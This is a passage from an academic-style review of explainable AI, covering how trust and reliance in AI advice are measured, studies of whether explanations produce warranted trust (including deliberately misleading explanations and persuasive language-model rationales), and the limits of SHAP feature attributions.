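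Others deny that trust must be directed at something with a mind. Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* argues that people really do trust inanimate objects. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust in which a person stops asking whether something will work, as when a climber puts doubts about her rope out of her mind. In the New Statesman (2021), he observes that people can feel betrayed by their own hands or memory, so feeling betrayed does not require another person. But unquestioning trust is a poor model for the trust that explanations should produce. Mayer and colleagues' account of trust requires people to recognise the risk they are taking, and a loan officer who has stopped questioning a model is unlikely to notice when it fails.

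Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. This is enough for the study of explanations, because researchers can ask whether the loan officer's attitude depends on what the model can do without first deciding whether to call it trust. Ryan's concern about responsibility still applies, since a bank remains responsible for its decisions however trustworthy its model is.

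### Four loan officers

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a model that scores applicants. The contract is that the score will identify which applicants at their branch are likely to default.

- **Warranted trust.** Maria compares past scores with what borrowers went on to do. She finds the scores accurate and follows them. If the bank switched to a worse model, her comparisons would reveal it and her trust would fall.
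- **Unwarranted trust.** Tom follows the same accurate model because he likes its coloured charts. His decisions are as good as Maria's for now, but a worse model with the same charts would keep his trust.
- **Warranted distrust.** Aisha's branch is in a country where the model has never been tested. A faithful explanation shows her that the score depends heavily on postcodes, which mean something different there. The model does in fact perform badly at her branch, and she ignores it. If engineers retrained it on local data, the explanation would change and she would have less reason for distrust.
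- **Forced reliance without trust.** Daniel expects the scores to be wrong, but the bank will dismiss him if he departs from them. He relies on the model as much as Maria does, and a record of their decisions could not distinguish them.

Real people are often a mixture of Maria and Tom. Someone impressed by both the record and the charts would lose some, but not all, of her trust if the model got worse. It is therefore better to think of warrant as a matter of degree.

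Aisha's case shows why explainable AI should not aim simply to increase trust. Jacovi and colleagues restate its aim as making a model more trustworthy, raising trust in a trustworthy model or raising distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract. Suppose loan officers rate their trust in a sound model at 60 out of 100 and in a faulty one at 50. One kind of explanation moves the ratings to 75 and 65, and another moves them to 75 and 25. In a study of only the sound model, the two kinds would look equally successful. But the first adds 15 points to both models, so the officers are no better at telling them apart. It may help if they had trusted the sound model too little, but it raises their trust in the faulty one just as much. A more attractive screen might have the same effect. The extra trust is unwarranted because it does not depend on what the model can do,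 and an explanation that raises trust in every system alike fails the goal.

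## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by recording what people do with a system's advice. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reviewed 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. The choice of measure matters because an explanation can change people's behaviour without changing their questionnaire answers. Some common measures also improve when people simply follow the system's advice more often.

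### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire predates modern AI. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to base it on what people mean by trust rather than on a theory of trust. They asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics which words relate to trust, then had 120 people rate how closely 96 words relate to trust or distrust. Other participants compared words in pairs so that the researchers could group similar ones.

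They used these groups to write 12 statements, which users rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". The journal version appeared in 2000.

Jian and colleagues found that the more closely people associated a word with trust, the less they associated it with distrust (correlation about −0.95), and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. But this finding is about the meanings of words, and somebody who knows that "honest" and "deceptive" are opposites can still feel both impressed by a system and wary of it. An expert review in George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales adds that the researchers tested words, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements they published.

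*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the scale works for AI. The study showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and asked them to rate both. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, but a single score running from distrust to trust fitted them poorly. The split may partly reflect the wording, since all the distrust statements are negative and some people answer negative statements differently whatever the subject.

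This affects how researchers should score the questionnaire. Many reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12. Suppose one user has no opinion and answers 4 throughout, while another finds the system both capable and suspicious and answers 5 throughout. Their averages are almost identical, at 4.0 and about 4.2. With separate scores, the second user is higher on both trust and distrust. An explanation that reveals a fault ought to raise distrust, but Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

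The scale may also be biased. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it skews towards positive ratings. This is a small problem for an experiment that compares two groups on the same questionnaire, but a bigger one for a company that cites an average above the midpoint as proof that customers trust its product. Researchers also often reword the statements, for instance replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and seldom check whether the new version still works.

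Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a shorter trust scale specifically for explainable AI. Its items include whether a tool's outputs are predictable and whether the user can count on it to be correct all the time. Nobody should fully agree with the second item about an imperfect tool, so a very high score could indicate too much trust.

A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is warranted, because Maria and Tom, the two loan officers who trusted the same accurate model for different reasons, might give identical answers.

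### Measures of behaviour

Three common measures record how much people use advice:

- **Agreement** is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice.
- **Switching** is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one.
- **Weight of advice** applies to numerical estimates and measures how far people move towards the AI's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

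If a surveyor values a house at £200,000, sees an AI valuation of £240,000 and settles on £230,000, the weight she gives the advice is 30,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

Agreement can overstate reliance, because a person who never looks at the advice still agrees with it whenever she reaches the same answer. Switching and weight of advice avoid this problem, but they require her to give an answer before she sees the advice. None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right.

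Accuracy does, but it can rise for the wrong reason. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a person who makes yes-or-no decisions and cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right with probability p and she follows a share A of its advice, her expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

If an AI is right 70% of the time on a task with two options, a user who follows a random half of its advice scores 50%, and one who follows a random 90% scores 66%. An explanation that only made users follow the advice more often could therefore raise their accuracy by 16 percentage points without helping them recognise any of the AI's mistakes.

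### Why people's answers and actions differ

How much people say they rely on an AI only roughly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two had a correlation of 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Participants who based their decisions on the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less.

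Reliance also depends on more than trust. Daniel, for example, distrusted the scores but followed them to keep his job. Schoeffer and colleagues list perceived risk and self-confidence among the other influences. A doctor who generally trusts a diagnostic tool may still reject one of its suggestions because she has seen a test result the tool did not have.

A trust questionnaire typically asks for an overall opinion of the system, whereas reliance varies from one decision to the next. Researchers interested in both therefore have to measure them separately.

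### Deciding before and after the advice

To find out what the advice changed, many researchers ask participants to decide twice. The participant gives her own answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this design to calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
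- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI initially gave the same answer, since nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

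Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most influential. People with the highlights switched to correct advice more often (38.9% against 29.6%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. They kept their own answer when the advice was wrong about as often as the others (69.5% against 71.9%).

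Average trust was also nearly the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, although it was 86% accurate in general.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they behave. They may stick to that first answer, or they may have thought harder than they otherwise would, and either effect could make them less willing to switch. Many real decisions also have no separate first step. A loan officer, for example, usually sees the model's score along with the application. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating first answers from those of other people who did the task without AI, although this too is only an approximation.

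### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications, each with a right answer of yes or no. Before she sees the AI's advice, she and the AI are both right in 58 cases and both wrong in 8. Only she is right in 12, and only the AI is right in 22. Alone, she would get 70 right and the AI would get 80. Assume she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The table shows her results with the advice alone and with advice plus explanations.

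| First answers | Cases | Finally right, no explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The explanations seem to have improved accuracy, which rises from 78% to 80%. Relative AI reliance also rises, from 50% (11 of 22) to 82% (18 of 22), but relative self-reliance falls from 75% (9 of 12) to 33% (4 of 12).

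Without explanations, she switches to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time, a gap of 25 points. With explanations, the figures are 82% and 67%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. She has become more willing to follow the AI but worse at choosing when to do so. She would also have scored 80 by following it every time, without reading any applications. Following it only when it was right would have given her 92.

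According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person generally improves on the AI's accuracy only if she prevents more mistakes by keeping her own answer than she causes by doing so. Without explanations she prevents 9 and causes 11, so she is less accurate than the AI alone. With explanations she prevents 4 and causes 4, so she is only as accurate as the AI alone.

Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people given feature attributions, but resisted wrong advice less often than people given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants were no better at catching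 the AI's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on what appropriate reliance is. In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results down to 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour, and found three views:

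- The traditional view, in 10 studies, says that people should end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice.
- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, is that of Schemmer and colleagues. It considers only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.
- The dominance view, in two studies, asks whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

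The choice of view can change the results considerably. In the loan officer example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases. On the traditional view, the officer over-relies on it whenever her final answer matches its mistake, which happens in 11 of the 20 cases (55%) without explanations. In eight of those 11, she had already made the same mistake before seeing any advice. The appropriateness view excludes these eight cases and counts over-reliance in 3 of the remaining 12 (25%). A reader who saw these percentages in different studies might think they described very different people.

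Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results for interventions meant to improve reliance. They classed the effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. They listed explanations based on features or examples among the interventions that had no effect. "Cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, was among the more successful interventions. But Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, point out that it can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. A study that measured only over-reliance would miss that increase. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance.

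These counts are little help in judging how large the effects are or whether they would occur at work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real model. Novices may miss an error that an experienced loan officer would notice at once. They also have less to lose from a bad decision. Nearly all the studies used tasks with one right answer, so their measures are hard to apply to a language model that drafts a letter or suggests a plan.

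### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

All these measures judge reliance by how each case turned out. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of patients like the one a doctor is seeing, and she overrides it on a hunch. If she happens to be right, the usual definition counts this as appropriate reliance, even though overriding the AI was a poor bet. Fok and Weld (2023) discuss problems with this definition in *In Search of Verifiability*. They propose judging the decision by how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do, which is called "strategy-graded" reliance elsewhere in the literature.

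Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a method. They define a person's reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare three scores:

- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always chooses whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to be right.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
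- B is the real person's score.

The reliance loss, R − Rₘ, comes from following the AI too much or too little overall. The discrimination loss, Rₘ − B, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together, to compare experiments.

The loan officer and the AI disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 22 of them, so she should follow it in 65% of those cases. The table applies the method to her results, using case counts rather than percentages.

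| | No explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the AI | 14 of 34 (41%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| R, ideal score | 92 | 92 |
| Rₘ, best score at her level of reliance | 84 | 88 |
| B, actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 8 | 4 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 8 |

Without explanations, she follows the AI too rarely. Even if she chose her 14 cases perfectly, she would miss 8 in which it was right. With explanations, she follows it in 4 cases too many, which is a smaller error, but her discrimination loss grows from 6 to 8, cancelling half of the improvement. The bank might have improved her overall level of reliance just by telling her that the AI is right 80% of the time. Explanations would be more useful if they helped her identify the cases in which it is wrong.

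The ideal score of 92 assumes that something in each application shows whose answer is right. If some of the AI's mistakes are random, nobody could detect them, and it is unfair to blame the officer for all of the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues recognise this problem. Their main calculation sets an upper limit by letting the ideal decision-maker learn from the experiment's own outcomes. They also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, which supported the same conclusions.

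Guo and colleagues used the method to re-examine three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admissions test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not significantly improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

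In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting both instead of the AI alone. No explanation, however good, could therefore have produced much complementary performance.

In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

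## Whether explanations produce warranted trust

Explanations tend to raise people's trust in AI a little. There is much weaker evidence that they raise it only when that trust is warranted. In several experiments, explanations made people more trusting or more confident but no better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

### Whether explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis reviewed 90 studies and estimated the correlation between explainability and trust at about 0.19, which means that differences in explainability account for less than 4% of the differences in trust. Chance explains only about a fifth of the variation between the studies' results, and the review's estimate of the remaining variation implies that the true correlation is near zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others.

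A correlation does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already like a system may also think more highly of its explanations. It is also unclear how Atf and Lewis obtained correlations from the 30 studies that used interviews, observation or other qualitative methods.

The results for clinicians are just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and made no clear difference in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two doctors.

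The two largest studies in that review differ on whether explanations increase trust. In a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. The other study gave 223 doctors X-rays with or without annotations explaining the AI's advice. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, but they helped doctors without specialist training in radiology make more accurate diagnoses.

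### Dermatologists and a skin cancer AI

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. The AI detects features that specialists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the features it found and outlines them on the image.

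In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation and level of confidence as well. They rated their trust in each AI diagnosis from 1 to 10.

| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
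| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust when the AI was confident | – | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust when the AI was uncertain | – | 6.67 | 6.96 |

The AI's diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. Clinicians also agreed with more of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations, although this increase could be due to chance.

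Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5%, but the average score rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95. The 17.5% is presumably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases from low scores. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%. All the clinicians also went through the phases in the same order, so growing familiarity with the AI may explain some of the increase.

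The last two rows of the table matter more for warranted trust. The researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence to reflect how likely it was to be right, so clinicians had good reason to trust its uncertain diagnoses less. But they trusted uncertain and confident diagnoses equally, even when the screen showed the AI's confidence.

The doctors' trust depended much more on whether the AI's diagnosis matched their own. It averaged 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.80 when they did not. This is partly reasonable, since two independent opinions that match are more likely to be right. But doctors who trust an AI mainly when its diagnosis matches theirs will seldom use it to correct their mistakes.

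One of the studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review found a similar problem among 41 medical practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy. Explanations made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's advice before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. They gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students first answered alone, could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a written rationale.

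The students' accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then to 48.8% when they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. The explanations made the students more confident in their answers, which were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

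With only 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. A follow-up with 100 students, 20 in each group, also found no significant difference in accuracy between those who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a rationale, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option.

### Winning trust for a biased model

The explanations in the studies above were meant to be accurate, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built misleading ones in *How do I fool you?* They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when predicting whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender.

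The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students considered most relevant. They wrote three rule lists to explain the model, each matching its predictions in 97% to 99% of cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
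|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The students' written comments also showed that race and gender drove their answers. They trusted the model when the explanation hid these features, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

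An explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still mislead people about which features the model uses. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and people object to the use of x₂ but not x₁. The model labels a defendant risky when x₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation matches the model in every case, yet it cites a feature the model never uses. Because other facts about a defendant correlate with race, a method that judges explanations only by how well they match the model's outputs could produce a misleading one by accident.

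Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model through several explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask, although six students are too few to be sure.

### Transparent models and missed errors

A transparent model, which Rudin recommends instead, avoids this problem, but people still have to notice its flaws. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether people notice such flaws.

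Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions predicted the same price for each apartment used to compare the groups.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so transparency improved their understanding. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. They would have done better by following it more, because it was more accurate than they were.

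The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the transparent model and the black box almost disappeared.

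These results come from laypeople and depend heavily on one invented apartment. An estate agent might have spotted the problem immediately. Still, the results show that people can miss a fault that is clearly visible.

### Persuasive rationales from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. Rationales written by language models shifted their ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers, even though people need little help with such questions.

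In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could not easily check. They gave 125 high school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

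The last column of the table shows how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. It would be zero for people who could not tell them apart.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
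| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures do not fully support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

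The two-sided arguments are still promising, because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

People's sense of being informed was a poor indicator of how well they judged the AI's answers. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though another model had written the argument afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

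People may trust an AI more appropriately when they can learn how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very effective at persuading people to accept false answers to science questions. But participants who had feedback on the correct answers relied more on an AI that had been helpful than on one that had not. This resembles the test for warranted trust, but people passed it only in part, and feedback on past answers allowed them to adjust.

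The strongest evidence in favour of written rationales comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the US law school admissions test, along with answers from an AI that got six of them right. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its rationales scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. They agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

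This may be because readers can check a verbal argument more easily against a verbal question than against a visual puzzle. But the experiment included only four wrong AI answers, so the result may depend on how convincing their rationales happened to be. Even with rationales, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Getting people to use explanations

An explanation cannot help people who do not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from an AI. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

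The participants were not necessarily careless. Those who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took their time, and the hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer. People seem to read explanations selectively, since they took little more than half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. They therefore risk missing mistakes that they and the AI have both made.

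In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. They tried to disrupt this habit with cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

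Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

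Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, people did roughly five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong. They still did much worse than people who had no AI in the cases where the AI was wrong.

Participants also found the system more complex with cognitive forcing, and those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance. Cognitive forcing helped both people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who do not to identify the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first group became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

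Another approach is to improve the explanation itself. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range instead of a single value. For example, the AI would have priced a house higher if the house had between 115 and 140 square metres of floor space.

The 236 participants estimated house prices with the AI's help and later chose whether to use its estimate or their own. Those who saw interval counterfactuals made more accurate estimates, and chose the AI's estimate more often, than those who saw no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals and feature scores had no significant effect. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant either, so the study does not establish that interval counterfactuals are better than the other two.

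The study does not show that the extra trust was warranted. The AI's estimates were generally better than the participants' own, so relying on it more was usually a good idea, but the study did not test whether interval counterfactuals helped people reject its bad estimates. The counterfactuals did not help people predict the AI's estimates for new houses, and their effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

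### When a fall in trust is a success

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that explanations should lower trust in bad models, as happened with Aisha, the loan officer whose model was untested in her country. Atf and Lewis cite Rudin and colleagues, who remark that interpretable models may create distrust as well as trust.

The reply changes how to interpret the small average correlation between explainability and trust. Suppose explanations raise trust in ten sound models by 15 points and lower it in ten faulty models by 15 points. Average trust stays the same, so a review that combined all 20 results would find no effect, even though the explanations had worked as they should. The correlation, whether weak or strong, is therefore not evidence of whether explanations succeed.

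But the distrust has to be warranted. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, complex or contradictory explanations could also lower clinicians' trust, and a confusing explanation is not evidence of a bad model. The reply also can't be used to defend the skin cancer explanations, since trust rose in the AI's uncertain diagnoses as well as its confident ones.

The bail experiment is the best support for it. When Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation included race and gender, only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model, almost the same as among those who saw the model itself. These students knew which fault would matter to them, and the explanation showed it clearly. The people estimating apartment prices could also see that their model wrongly added $350,000 for each bathroom, but nothing had prompted them to look for this fault. However, the bail experiment did not include a fair model,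 so it cannot show whether the same kind of explanation would have reduced trust in a good model.

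## Causal claims about the model: what produced this output

The law students in the bail experiment mostly refused to trust a model once they saw that it used race and gender. They had learned that a defendant's race could change the model's output, which is a causal fact about the model. Knowing how a model works does not explain what causes people to miss court dates or default on loans.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that methods for explaining a neural network investigate cause and effect inside the network, which need not match anything in the world. A network is also unusually easy to investigate, because an experimenter can observe every variable in it and set any of them. For example, a bank can test whether an applicant's postcode affected her score by changing only the postcode and running the model again, even if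 it does not know why borrowers default.

The applicant usually can't run this experiment because she has no access to the model. She depends on the bank's explanation, and many explanations don't include the results of any such experiment.

### What a SHAP score measures

SHAP compares one output with the model's average output and divides the difference among the features. Suppose a model uses only debt and late payments. It predicts a 70% chance of repayment on average and 50% for one applicant, so SHAP divides the 20-percentage-point difference between the two features. To do this, SHAP reveals the applicant's details to the model one at a time, fills in the hidden ones with values from other applicants, and averages the resulting predictions.

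Suppose the model predicts 70% with neither her debt nor her late payments revealed, 55% with only her debt, 60% with only her late payments, and 50% with both. Revealing her debt first lowers the prediction by 15 points, and then revealing her late payments lowers it by another 5. In the reverse order, each lowers it by 10. SHAP averages the two orders, so debt gets −12.5 points and late payments get −7.5.

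The scores depend on how the method fills in hidden features. If it uses values that usually accompany the revealed ones, a feature the model ignores can still get a large score because it helps predict the features the model does use. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy by Janzing and colleagues, who treat the inputs as causes of the output and fill in hidden features as if somebody had set them from outside.

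Even then, the score compares the applicant with an average and does not show what would happen if her details changed. For example, suppose a model has a single feature x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and its output is f(x) = x². The average output is 1/3, and the feature's score is the whole difference from that average, x² − 1/3.

| x | Output | SHAP score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
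| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.08 | Output falls |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.08 | Output rises |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.00 | Output rises |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | Output rises |

The score has the same negative value at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, but raising x raises the output at 0.5 and lowers it at −0.5, so nobody could work out the effect from the score. A score of zero also doesn't mean that x has no effect.

All four scores are correct as comparisons with the average, but some researchers mistakenly read such scores as effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer drug trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival.

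### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising an applicant's income slightly would raise her score or that it would lower it. The user sees only the feature attribution. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of baseline cases.
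- The attribution is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.
- Some of the baseline cases lie outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about.
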